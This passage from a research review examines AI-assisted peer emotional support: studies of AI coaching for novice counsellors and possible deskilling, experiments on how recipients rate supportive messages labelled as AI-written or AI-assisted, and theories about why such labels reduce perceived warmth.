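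Louie and colleagues think empathy fell because of how the simulated clients behaved. The expert counsellors who designed the clients had told them to resist advice, so novices who suggested solutions met with doubt and learned to make fewer suggestions. But the clients responded no differently to empathic sentences than to flat ones. For example, if a novice asks a client with a stressful job, "Have you tried talking to your boss?", the client says it wouldn't help, and the novice drops the idea. If the novice says, "It must be a real struggle," the client carries on in the same tone, so the novice gets no sign that empathy helped. The last client was also less forthcoming, which may have led novices to ask for facts instead of expressing empathy. Everyone met the three clients in the same order, so some of the decline may reflect the last client rather than the practice. However, novices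 who had received feedback also faced that client and did not become less empathic.

The people who practised alone did not notice the problem. Their confidence in their listening and questioning skills rose significantly while their empathy fell. Afterwards, 48% of them listed their suggestions as something they had done well, compared with 14% of those who received feedback. One explained, "I do not want to leave them with nothing, and nowhere to go". A lack of feedback may also help explain why TalkLife supporters' replies became less warm over the years.

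Model-based scoring is a limitation here too. The classifiers were moderately accurate, with F1 scores between 0.56 and 0.77 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The researchers trained the classifiers on the same expert comments they used to train the feedback model, so both reflect the same view of good counselling.

Some participants disliked the feedback. One novice, whom the model had corrected on six of seven replies, said, "It feels like nothing's ever going to be right for this AI", and worried about becoming an "off the shelf counselor". A participant with experience in addiction work found the model's emphasis on empathy "a little scary" in a case that might call for child protection services. Some also felt less secure in the last conversation without feedback, a small, early sign of reliance.

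### Longer studies and other learners

Studies that go beyond one session have less encouraging results. Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, put a spoken version of CARE into a graduate psychotherapy course for five weeks. After each practice session, the software randomly assigned each of the 25 students one of four ways to review it. One way set the student's reply beside the AI's alternative and asked the student to write a third. Students found this the most useful, rating it 5.9 out of 7 against 4.6 for the basic version.

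Students who reviewed replies this way accepted the AI's version outright for only five of 17 replies. They kept two of their own unchanged and rewrote ten as a mixture of the two. In the next session, however, the share of replies in which they asked good questions fell by about 13 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the students were trying techniques the classifiers do not measure. The drop may also be due to chance, since it was barely significant and the researchers compared several skills and several ways of reviewing. As in the CARE trial, students' sense of having learned did not match the measured change.

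A British trial used a more independent measure, scores from human examiners in the usual clinical exams. Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, randomly gave 22 of 50 medical students three months of practice with a simulated patient on top of their normal course. Those students improved somewhat more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. A trial this small could easily miss a modest benefit. The simulator also lacked the feedback engine added later, so the trial may have tested practice more than coaching. Wang and colleagues also cite a trial of 378 students in which practice with an AI improved self-reported communication skills less than practice with actors.

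In *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (2026), 22 novice counsellors who received AI feedback on their replies to resistant clients improved substantially more than 21 who did not. But the researchers scored the replies with the same model that had produced the feedback.

None of these studies tested supporters weeks after their coaching ended, or in conversations with real seekers. *Adapting from Downturns* (2026) uses conversation data from Crisis Text Line to study how volunteers' conversational skills develop over the long term. A platform that keeps such records could probably run the missing test by offering coaching to a random half of its new volunteers and comparing the two groups' later conversations.

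### When live help goes away

Coaching ends before the supporter starts to write, so coaching studies measure what people can do on their own, while studies of live help usually measure what they can do with the tool. The HAILEY trial, for instance, can't show how supporters would have written after losing the AI's suggestions.

The longest record comes from the Indian crisis line. In the survey by Pham and colleagues, 69.6% of counsellors agreed that the drafting copilot had improved their skills. Agreement was highest among those with less than six months of experience and lowest among those with more than three years. In interviews, 55% of counsellors raised concerns about losing skills. One worried about moving from text to phone calls without the copilot: "I will not really be able to develop my own skills". A volunteer with less than six months of experience had already generated more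 than 10,000 drafts with the copilot.

Both groups could be right. A new counsellor who reads hundreds of competent drafts may pick up useful phrases but never practise finding one under pressure. Novices in the CARE trial were overconfident, so self-reports cannot settle which effect is larger. Pham and colleagues did not test any counsellors without the copilot.

Studies of other skills lend some support to the worry that supporters will come to rely on AI, though only by analogy. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a series of randomised trials in which people who had used AI gave up sooner and did worse once they had to work without it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged whether information was true or false over four weeks. Talking to an AI raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points,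 but their accuracy on new items without it declined over the same period. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review that describes several studies in which people did better work while they had AI, but afterwards had no advantage or did worse.

Unlike these tasks, comforting someone has no right answer. A person who lets an AI judge a news story does none of the judging, but a supporter given a draft still has to read the seeker's post and decide whether the draft suits it. How much thinking supporters skip depends on the form of help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) centers on the distinction between AI use that replaces people's thinking and use that keeps them engaged. In that experiment, some people received feedback that encouraged them to think about when to ask the AI for answers. Afterwards, they did about as well without AI as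 people who had never had it, but no better.

By that standard, coaching carries little risk because supporters do the writing, one-click drafts carry the most, and HAILEY's suggestions fall in between. Pham and colleagues similarly suspect that their own copilot favours efficiency over engagement because it asks counsellors to approve complete drafts. They suggest limiting how often counsellors can use it or offering smaller pieces of help.

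People who worry that AI coaching will erode skill also assume that supporters would otherwise have gained some. That is plausible for trained counsellors, but supporters on TalkLife did not become more empathic with experience. So a volunteer there who relies on suggestions may have less to lose than a psychology graduate on a crisis line, though the volunteer could still miss the chance to learn from good coaching.

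### What "emotional offloading" means

Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for handing mental work to a tool, such as a calculator. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, extends the idea to feelings in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. Ong worries about "emotional offloading" mainly in people who seek comfort. Just as students who have AI write their essays may not learn to think, people who take every problem to a chatbot may not learn to handle difficulties or build relationships. Ong is more hopeful about AI that coaches people to support one another.

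Others apply the idea to the person giving support. Fortune (2026) quotes Leena Rinne, an executive at the training company Skillsoft, on "socially offloading". In Rinne's example, an employee asked an AI to interpret a message from her boss, which she suspected an AI had written, and the AI then offered her a draft reply. She felt she was not learning how to work with him. Skillsoft sells training in such skills, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but something similar could happen on a support forum if both sides used AI.

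Experiments also suggest that people give less empathy when they think an AI can supply it. *Go Cry to GPT* (Shastry and Gray, 2026) reports four studies in which people who saw AI as capable of empathy became more willing to leave the comforting to ChatGPT. They asked fewer empathic questions and spent less time comforting others. According to the abstract, people were also less willing to empathise with someone who had already received support from an AI. Some of that may be reasonable, since a person who has already been comforted may need less comfort. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* goes further and predicts that people will "happily offload their empathic responsibilities" once others turn to AI, but this is a theoretical argument, not a finding.

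These studies concern people who leave the comforting to a chatbot. A peer supporter who uses AI to write a reply is still offering support, and may be answering a post they would otherwise have ignored. If AI help makes replying less of a burden, as it did for PeerPen's users, it could lead more people to offer support while giving each of them less practice.

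## How do recipients react when they learn that AI helped?

People rate a supportive message lower when they believe an AI wrote it, and in some experiments they rate it just as low when they believe an AI only helped. The drop is modest, usually between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation. But readers who don't know the source rate AI-written replies higher than replies written by strangers, so in most experiments a reply labelled as AI has still scored at least as well as one a stranger wrote alone. Nobody has yet tested how people seeking support on a forum react when they learn that a peer supporter had help from an AI.

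### The same replies under two labels

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers nine studies with 6,282 people. In the basic version, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply. Some believed another participant had written it, and others believed an AI had. An AI wrote every reply, with the same instructions for both groups, so only the label can explain a difference in ratings.

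Participants who believed a human had written the replies found them more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The gap in empathy ratings was 0.34 standard deviations in the first study. The pattern was the same with longer and shorter replies, different delays and different language models.

Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, independently repeated the first study with 272 people and a different model, and got the same result. Replies received an average rating of 9.15 out of 10 when labeled as human and 8.46 when labeled as AI, so people still rated them highly when they thought a machine had answered.

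The AI label lowered scores more for some kinds of empathy than for others. In one of the nine studies, Rubin and colleagues had the model write replies that stressed understanding the person's feelings, sharing those feelings, or caring and wanting to help. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, a summary from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, where some of the researchers work, reports that replies stressing understanding scored almost the same under either label. The other two kinds scored higher when participants thought a person had written them. Zhao's replication suggests the same pattern, although Rubin and colleagues did not find this difference in their first study.

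In the job-stress exchange, "It must be a real struggle!" mainly shows understanding, while "I'm there for you" promises care. If the pattern carries over, an AI label would weaken the second sentence more than the first. That would suit a tool like HAILEY, which supplied the first sentence and kept the supporter's own promise. But a seeker told only that AI helped would not know which sentence the supporter wrote.

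### Suspicion without a label

Rubin and colleagues also asked participants in the human-label group how much they thought an AI had helped their correspondent, though nobody had suggested that it had. The more help they suspected, the less empathic and supportive they found the reply. This finding is the closest to AI-assisted peer support, because these participants believed that a person was supporting them and doubted only how that person had written the message.

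The evidence from suspicious readers is weaker than the comparison of labels, because the researchers did not assign people to be suspicious. Someone who finds a reply flat may decide afterwards that an AI was involved. And since an AI had written all the replies, the suspicious readers may have received the ones that sounded most like AI.

Zhao did not find a significant effect of suspicion, but the study tested whether suspicion mattered more under the human label than under the AI label, which is hard to detect with 272 people. Among people who saw the human label, Zhao's figures imply that ratings fell by about 0.3 points on the ten-point scale for each standard deviation increase in suspicion, a slope that is just statistically significant when taken alone (p is about 0.03). Zhao also wonders whether people are growing more tolerant of AI help as it becomes common, as long as they believe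 a person stands behind the message.

If seekers give lower ratings when they suspect AI help, a supporter who doesn't disclose it avoids only part of the drop. The rest depends on how many seekers suspect it.

### Who wrote it and who is said to have written it

Rubin and colleagues used only AI-written replies in these comparisons, so they could not show how a labelled AI reply compares with a reply a person wrote. An experiment has to vary the real author and the stated author separately to show that.

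In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a difficult situation in their own lives and received a reply from either a person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. The researchers varied which one they named as the author. The AI's replies made participants feel more heard than the human ones did, and the AI was also better at detecting their emotions. But participants felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI, whoever had written it. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so, as Ovsyannikova and colleagues note, participants felt equally heard by the person and the AI when the labels were accurate.

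In medicine, who actually wrote an answer has affected empathy ratings much more than who people were told wrote it. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, took 65 questions that patients posted on a Reddit forum, with a physician's answer and a ChatGPT answer to each. They showed each of 1,454 people one question and one answer, asked them to imagine they were the patient, and told them, truthfully or not, who had written the answer. The table gives the average empathy ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

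| Real author | Participants believed a physician wrote it | Participants believed a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Changing the label from physician to chatbot lowered ratings by 0.25 to 0.35 points, while changing the real author from chatbot to physician lowered them by about a full point. Chatbot answers therefore scored 0.72 points higher than physicians' answers when both were labelled correctly. The physicians were not trying hard to comfort anyone, and trained coders who did not know who wrote the answers found theirs far more hurried than ChatGPT's. In that respect they resemble peer supporters, who also answer strangers on a forum in their spare time.

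In other work, the AI label has hardly mattered. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) asked 641 people to rate advice to a friend facing a break-up. Half of the texts came from GPT-4 and half from people, all chosen because earlier readers had found them the most human. Raters preferred the AI's texts whatever the label. The AI label lowered the quality rating of the AI's texts from 4.13 to 3.91 out of 5, and of the human texts from 3.64 to 3.52. These drops, about 0.2 and 0.1 standard deviations, did not reach the strict threshold the researchers had set. A second experiment with 500 people also found little evidence of a label effect.

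In the first experiment, neither the human nor the AI texts had a reliable lead when raters judged whether the author seemed to have been through something similar or to feel the same. With honest labels, the human texts scored 3.46 and the AI texts 3.23. So AI has the least advantage on shared experience, which is the peer supporter's strong point.

Festor and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than beliefs about the author. That may hold for onlookers like their participants, who graded advice to an invented friend. In the experiments by Rubin and Yin, participants had written about their own experiences, and the effect of the authorship label was clearer. The studies also differ in topic, model and scale, which may explain some of the difference.

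Many readers also miss labels. Festor and colleagues had to exclude 288 of their 931 participants who, despite three reminders, could not correctly recall what they had been told about the author. Ruben and colleagues kept only people who could name the stated author, which left 978 who believed it was a physician and 476 who believed it was a chatbot. Experiments like these measure the effect on readers who notice the label. A short notice under a forum reply would probably affect fewer people.

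### When the AI only helped

Most of these experiments present the author as either a human or an AI. Messages from peer supporters who use AI usually combine the work of both, so either label can mislead. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that readers trusted headlines with this label less because they assumed that AI had done all the work. A more exact label that also credits the person might reduce trust less.

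The best test so far gives little support for that hope. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 1,050 people four short exchanges in which a patient asked about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. Everyone read the same answers, but the researchers attributed them to a physician, an AI, or a "human + AI" team. Compared with the physician label, the AI label lowered empathy ratings by 0.27 standard deviations and the team label by 0.26. Reliability ratings fell by similar amounts. Participants rated the answers equally easy to understand under all three labels, so they were not simply giving lower ratings on everything.

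A second study, with 1,230 people representative of the British population, produced the same pattern. Participants were also less willing to follow advice labeled as involving AI in any way. In this study, the team label described a chatbot's answer that a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented, which is drafting with a human in the loop. The label was accurate, because ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had edited them. Participants gave the doctor's review no credit on these measures.

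The wording may explain part of this, because the label presented the chatbot as the writer and the doctor as the reviser. Reis and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted a combination of human and AI considerably more after researchers assured them that humans would stay in charge of decisions.

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, varied how much AI help they reported to readers, rather than how they described it. In Japan, 261 people read texts of about 20 sentences and rated the author. The researchers then told them that AI had written or edited some percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%, highlighted those sentences and asked for the ratings again. AI had actually written all the texts, and a person had lightly corrected them.

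The larger AI's stated share of the writing, the lower readers rated the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. The drop was largest for personal letters, where ratings of the author's caring fell by about half a point more per question, on a seven-point scale, than for factual descriptions. The letters included one to a friend in hospital, which was the closest the study came to emotional support. One reader, who believed that AI had produced 30% of it, wrote, "I just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice". An AI share of only 10% led one reader of an apology letter to doubt that it was sincere.

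Other readers did not mind. The most common favourable comment, in 183 of 929 responses, was that the AI had helped appropriately, and about two-thirds of those comments concerned texts with a stated AI share below 50%. Opinion on the personal letters was evenly split, with 29 comments against using AI there and 29 in favour of accepting it as assistance. People who knew more about AI were more tolerant. Some readers who learned that AI had written none of the text thought better of the author than before.

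The study's design probably exaggerates the change. Participants answered the same questions twice, minutes apart, after learning one new fact, and many probably felt they should react to it. The writers were also fictional, so nobody lost trust in a person they knew. The ranking of text types is more credible than the size of the drops, because factual texts went through the same procedure as letters and showed smaller drops.

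### Does this carry over to peer support?

The AI label is likely to have a larger effect in peer support than in medicine. Patients want correct information, and a doctor's check should reassure them about that. Support seekers want someone to care, the quality Rubin and colleagues found most sensitive to the label. Nakano's readers also objected most to AI in personal letters. Kim and colleagues found that even PeerPen users who liked the drafted replies worried about how seekers would react to learning that AI had helped.

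On the other hand, people may have feared bad advice because the medical label meant that a chatbot had at least partly replaced a trained expert. That fear may apply less to peer supporters, who aren't trained experts. A supporter who writes most of a reply and accepts one AI suggestion is also closer to Nakano's 10% condition than to a doctor who revises a chatbot's answer.

Peer replies are short, though, so even a small AI contribution can make up a large share of the text. The HAILEY version of the job-stress reply is about two-thirds AI text, although the supporter may think of it as a little help with the opening. With coaching, the AI may have taught the supporter a great deal, but an honest label would put its share of the words at zero. No experiment has tested how recipients react when told that the person comforting them had practised with an AI.

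A label can disclose that AI helped with part of a message without identifying which part. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), for example, tested thank-you messages and apologies with a note that AI had helped write "parts of this message".

### Choosing a person, or waiting for one

A preference for humans is easier to see when people choose who will reply than when they rate a reply they have already received. Rubin and colleagues offered some participants an immediate AI reply or a human one after a delay, and many chose to wait. According to the institute's summary, they expected a person to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted speed or were curious. Some people chose to wait even when a person would only read what they had written and not reply.

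The preference for a human response has limits. Nautilus, a science magazine, reported on a talk by researcher Anat Perry, who described an experiment in which 40% of people would wait up to two years to hear from a human rather than hear from a chatbot at once. The other 60% chose the chatbot, and the two-year wait was presumably hypothetical.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) had people choose repeatedly between replies from a human and replies from an AI. In the first study, 152 participants imagined 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died. For each situation, they picked a reply from one of two truthfully labelled decks, "HUMAN" or "AI", and they chose the human deck 57.1% of the time. In two similar studies, the figures were 57.8% and 62.1%. In a fourth,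 people described six situations from their own lives and chose who should answer each one, picking a person 58.4% of the time.

Yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathic and felt more heard by them. The gap was over 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate assistants wrote the human replies. It was about 0.2 points when crisis responders and members of the public chosen for their good writing wrote them, and 0.26 points in the study of people's own situations. Wenger and colleagues call this combination the "AI empathy choice paradox".

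Part of the paradox may arise because participants rated replies only from the source they had picked, so the AI's ratings came from people who, at that moment, wanted an AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separated people's preference from the partner they got. Participants first said whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text chat and told them which kind they had. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in another.

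People who had wanted the AI and got it rated the conversation better than anyone else did. People who had wanted a person but got the AI rated it no more empathic or enjoyable than others rated their human partners, though they were somewhat more satisfied. When a language model scored the transcripts, the AI came out equally empathic towards both groups. So the two groups apparently heard similar replies differently.

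Between 63% and 76% of participants in these experiments chose the AI, the reverse of Wenger's result. Shi and colleagues suggest that expecting a conversation, instead of a single reply, made people more afraid that a stranger would judge them. The preference for a human therefore depends on what kind of human is available.

For peer support, the result about mismatched partners matters more than the percentages. Anyone can now ask a chatbot for comfort, free and at any hour, so a person who posts on a forum has usually chosen to hear from people. If a supporter's reply turns out to be largely an AI's, the seeker is in the position of Shi's participants who asked for a human and got a machine. In that group, the AI had almost no advantage left to offset the negative effect of an AI label. However, an AI-assisted reply still reflects the supporter's own judgement, which the AI's replies in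 the experiment did not.

### Does a disclosed AI-assisted reply still come out ahead?

The review *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing effects, an AI advantage and a label effect. Its companion paper, *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, treats them as separate questions. Gueorguieva and colleagues report a pooled estimate of 0.54 standard deviations for the AI advantage. For medical comparisons, *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger estimate of 0.87 from 13 studies, though the judges in those studies were stand-ins for patients.

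The label effect looks smaller, at 0.26 to 0.47 standard deviations in the single experiments with clear results. If the two effects add up, as they did for Ruben and colleagues, an openly labelled AI reply should still score 0.07 to 0.28 standard deviations higher than a person's. Experiments that directly compared accurately labelled AI and human replies mostly support this.

| Experiment | Who gave the ratings | AI reply labelled AI, against human reply labelled human |
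|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | People who had described their own situation | Level on feeling heard |
| Ruben and colleagues | People imagining they were the patient | AI ahead on empathy, 3.30 to 2.58 out of 5 |
| Festor and colleagues | Onlookers | AI ahead on quality, 3.91 to 3.64 out of 5 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues | Onlookers | AI reply preferred about 62% of the time |
| Wenger and colleagues, fourth study | People who had chosen the source for their own situation | AI ahead by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale |
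| Shi and colleagues | People in a live chat | AI ahead among those who had wanted AI, roughly level among those who had wanted a person |

These findings all concern replies that an AI wrote alone. When AI only assists, the gain in wording may be smaller while the penalty for disclosure stays the same. In the HAILEY trial, AI suggestions raised empathy scores by 0.24 standard deviations, while the "human + AI" label in the medical study lowered ratings by 0.26. On those figures, telling the seeker that AI helped would cancel the whole benefit. For supporters who found replying hard, the HAILEY gain was 0.43, which would still exceed the penalty.

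This arithmetic is only a rough guide, because the HAILEY figure comes from a classifier that scored text, and the medical figure from people who rated a doctor's advice to someone else. A full draft from a current model, accepted unchanged, would keep most of the AI advantage and might still be rated above unaided writing even when labelled. The awkward result is that the help involving the least input from the supporter loses the least from disclosure, at least in ratings by strangers.

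None of these experiments compares a disclosed AI-assisted reply with no reply at all, which is the alternative for many posts.

### What nobody has measured

The missing experiment would have some peer supporters write alone and others with AI help, tell only some seekers about the help, and ask the seekers whether they felt heard. Koko's trial with real users comes closest. Its founder said that the messages stopped working once people learned how they had been made, but this was a remark on social media, not a controlled comparison of messages with and without disclosure.

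Many participants in the laboratory studies described real troubles, but they did so because they were paid, not because they were seeking support, and they could close the page afterwards. Someone who posts at three in the morning because they can't face work has more at stake in whether a human replied. They might resent an AI label more than a paid participant would, or they might be too relieved at getting a reply to care.

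Researchers have not tested friends either, and in nearly all of this work the human alternative was a stranger. Wenger and colleagues ask how AI empathy would compare with empathy from someone the recipient knows. Learning that a friend used AI could hurt more, because people expect more of friends. It could also matter less, because a long friendship gives other evidence of care.

Another gap in the evidence concerns repeated contact, such as when someone on a forum hears from the same supporter for months. Shi and colleagues followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT daily for 28 days, and those who discussed personal matters shifted their preference away from people and towards AI. That suggests familiarity can soften objections to AI as a partner, but not whether it softens objections to a person who uses AI without saying so.

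Ratings taken minutes after a single reply also don't measure later effects. Ovsyannikova and colleagues mention research in which people who talked about their feelings for 25 minutes benefited whether they believed their partner was a person or an AI. If that holds for peer support, a seeker might rate a labelled reply lower and still feel better for having written the post. None of these experiments followed seekers long enough to show whether they answered the supporter, posted again or stopped asking for help.

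## Why does the same message count for less when AI helped write it?

A comforting message is partly evidence about the person who sent it, and AI help seems to weaken that evidence. Researchers disagree about whether readers take the message as evidence of the sender's character, effort, or likely future behavior. Some of the drop in ratings may also come from a dislike of machines, which could fade as people get used to them. Which explanation is right matters in practice because it affects whether a supporter who accepts one AI suggestion should lose as much credit as one who sends a whole AI-written draft.

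### What a message reveals about character

A condolence note makes its sender look kind because kind people are more likely to send one. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, by Khadpe, Wenzel, Loewenstein and Kaufman, starts from this idea and proposes that readers who see an AI label treat the note as weaker evidence that the sender is warm, rather than concluding that the sender is cold.

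The researchers measure the strength of the evidence with a *signal-validity ratio*, which comes from older research on how people judge character. Readers answer two questions on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 9 (extremely likely): would a warm person ever write like this, and would a cold person? The ratio is the warm rating divided by the sum of the two:

signal validity = warm rating ÷ (warm rating + cold rating)

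A ratio of 0.5 means that a warm person and a cold person are equally likely to send the message, so the message is not evidence of either. A higher ratio is evidence of warmth, and a lower one of coldness.

Suppose a reader gets a condolence note and rates how likely different senders would be to write it, giving a warm sender 8 and a cold sender 2 (the numbers are invented). The ratio is 8 ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.80. If the same note says that AI helped write it, the reader thinks a warm person might well have managed alone and lowers that rating to 6. A cold person could now produce the note easily, so that rating rises to 4. The ratio falls to 6 ÷ (6 + 4) = 0.60, so the note is still evidence of warmth, but weaker evidence.

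The same arithmetic suggests that the label should matter more between strangers. If the ratings were true probabilities, a warm sender would be four times as likely as a cold one to write the unlabelled note, but only one and a half times as likely to write the labelled one. A reader who thought a stranger equally likely to be warm or cold would end up 80% sure of the stranger's warmth without the label and 60% sure with it. A reader already 95% sure of an old friend's warmth would end up about 99% sure without the label and 97% sure with it. Peer supporters are usually strangers, so the label should matter more for them.

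Khadpe and colleagues tested the idea on 399 people in two studies. In the first, 119 people imagined planning a neighbourhood fair with a friend called John. The plan drew harsh criticism, and John sent either an apology or a message blaming the reader. Half the readers also saw the line "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". The label lowered the apology's ratio from 0.75 to 0.50, the point at which readers learn nothing about John from the message. The ratio for the blaming message rose from 0.39 to 0.50, so John seemed less cold, though that change could be due to chance.

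In the second study, 280 people read one of four messages from John and rated his warmth from 1 to 7.

| Message from John | No label | AI label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14 |

Only the two falls are statistically significant. For the unpleasant messages, boasts and blame, the studies give weak evidence that AI help makes the message seem kinder. They give better evidence that it doesn't make the sender seem colder, because the estimates are precise enough to make a fall of more than about a third of a point unlikely. If people simply thought less of anyone who used AI, John's warmth rating should have dropped in all four rows.

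John's competence rating did drop, from 4.70 to 4.09, regardless of what he had written. When the researchers asked people to guess why he had used AI, 73 of the 145 coded reasons were that he needed help finding the words, and only nine were disregard for the other person. This is mildly good news for peer supporters, because a seeker who learns about the AI may think the supporter is awkward but not indifferent.

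But John was fictional, and nobody had to reply to him. The scenario described him as a close friend, yet the label lowered his warmth rating by about a point, more than we would expect from the calculation for an old friend. Participants may have had too little history with an imagined friend to feel reassured.

Most replies on a support forum are meant to be warm, so it usually hurts the supporter when AI help makes a message count for less. The exception is an unwelcome truth, such as telling a seeker that they were unfair to their sister. Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier work in which people held a sender less responsible for a conversation that went badly if they knew that AI had shaped the messages. A seeker might take criticism less personally if it is labelled as AI-assisted.

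### Effort and cost

Biologists call a signal honest when it is hard to produce or hard to fake, and Khadpe and colleagues suggest that people see messages written without AI this way. Finding words for remorse or sympathy takes effort, so the words show that the sender felt strongly enough to make that effort. Effort can matter even when nobody doubts the sender's character, because a kind person who spends ten seconds on a reply has given the seeker less than an equally kind person who spends ten minutes.

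Ohio State University's *AI can help write a message to a friend* (2023) reports that people in a study by communication researcher Bingjie Liu thought a fictional friend had made less effort if the friend had used AI to write to them. Liu also compared help from AI with help from another person. Ohio State University's *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023) reports that the source of help made no significant difference to how much effort people saw, how satisfied they were with the friendship, how uncertain they felt about it, or how appropriate they found the help. This doesn't prove that the two kinds of help are equal, but it suggests that people mind a friend getting help with the words, whether from AI or a person.

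Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who worked on the nine studies of labelled replies, has tested the role of effort directly. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) describes experiments that varied how much effort went into telling a story and into responding to it. People reported more empathy, trust and support when they perceived more human effort.

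Wenger and colleagues found the same link in their experiments on choosing between human and AI replies. In three of the studies, each extra point of perceived effort on a five-point scale was associated with feeling 0.8 to 0.9 points more heard on a seven-point scale. The link was stronger for human replies than for AI ones, clearly so in two of the three. Yet in all four studies, participants rated the AI replies as having taken 0.2 to 0.8 points more effort than the human ones, even though they knew which were which.

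This complicates the view that people value human replies because only humans make an effort. Wenger and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered as though the AI were a person. People probably also judge effort from the text, and a long, attentive reply looks like hard work. The link could partly run the other way, since people who like a reply may assume that someone worked hard on it. If people judge effort partly by appearance, an AI draft could earn a peer supporter credit for work they didn't do, and the supporter would lose that credit when the seeker found out.

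Some of the effort that goes into a supportive reply isn't worth preserving. Kim and colleagues distinguish the struggle to find a first sentence, which keeps willing people from replying, from the work of attending to the seeker, deciding what to say and relating the seeker's experience to one's own. A tool that helps only with wording could leave a supporter more time for the seeker, but one that writes the whole reply also removes the attention and thought that made it a gift.

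Using AI can even look like extra effort. In the interviews for *From Content to Strategy*, most participants saw a partner's or relative's use of AI as a sign that the person was trying hard to maintain the relationship, though a few saw it as a shortcut. One participant, Kelly, nearly cried on learning that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. But these participants all used AI this way themselves, and they were talking about people close to them who had sought advice. A stranger who pastes in a finished paragraph shows much less effort.

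### A forecast of future behaviour

In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry offers another reason why effort matters, proposing that genuine empathy changes people's expectations about how close they are to someone and how committed that person will be. Someone who sits with a friend through a bad evening is likely to answer when that friend calls next month. When empathy takes little effort or is automated or outsourced, it no longer predicts much, and people value it less.

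Desmond Ong, one of the researchers on the nine studies, makes a similar point in the Association for Psychological Science article, which describes empathy as building relationships people can later draw on. The article also cites Princeton psychologist Molly Crockett's distinction between "thin" and "thick" empathy. Roughly, thin empathy is the sympathetic wording alone, which a chatbot can produce without effort. Thick empathy comes from someone who gives time and attention and shares some of the vulnerability. An AI-assisted reply can be either. A supporter might send an AI-written sentence and ask the next day how the meeting with the boss went, or send it and never think of the seeker again.

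If Perry is right, the AI label should do the most harm when the seeker hopes for continuing contact, such as with a regular who has answered their posts for months, and should hardly matter with a stranger who will never return. Nobody has made this comparison, and the existing evidence doesn't fit the prediction neatly. Participants in the work by Rubin and colleagues rated replies from supposed strangers lower when they suspected AI help, although they had no reason to expect further contact. Some were also willing to wait for a person who would only read about their experience and never reply. Such a reader can't offer future help, so these participants must have wanted something else, perhaps for another person to know what they had been through.

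Perry's earlier argument explains that wish better. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, summarise a 2023 article in which Perry gave two reasons why artificial empathy loses its value once people know its source. People no longer sense that anyone shares their pain or joy, and words that took no time or feeling don't show that this particular recipient matters. Both reasons would apply to someone who will never write back. People may respond to signs of commitment out of habit, even when no commitment can follow, but extending the forecasting account to those cases makes it harder to test.

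### Dislike of machines

*Algorithm aversion* is people's tendency to avoid algorithms, even ones that perform well. Wenger and colleagues accept that the preference for human empathy may be one case of it, since people also avoid AI advice about relationships and moral dilemmas. If algorithm aversion were the only cause, an AI label should lower ratings of every kind of message on every quality.

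Prejudice against AI may explain why John seemed less competent, but it can't easily explain why people discount warmth in particular. AI labels didn't make John's boasts and blame seem colder, and friends lost about as much credit for getting help from a person as from AI. Rubin and colleagues found the largest losses in caring and shared feeling. In the second experiment by Festor and colleagues, which repeated the label on every page, the AI label significantly lowered ratings of overall quality and of whether the author seemed to feel something similar, but not ratings of understanding. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that onlookers still preferred AI replies when they knew AI had written them.

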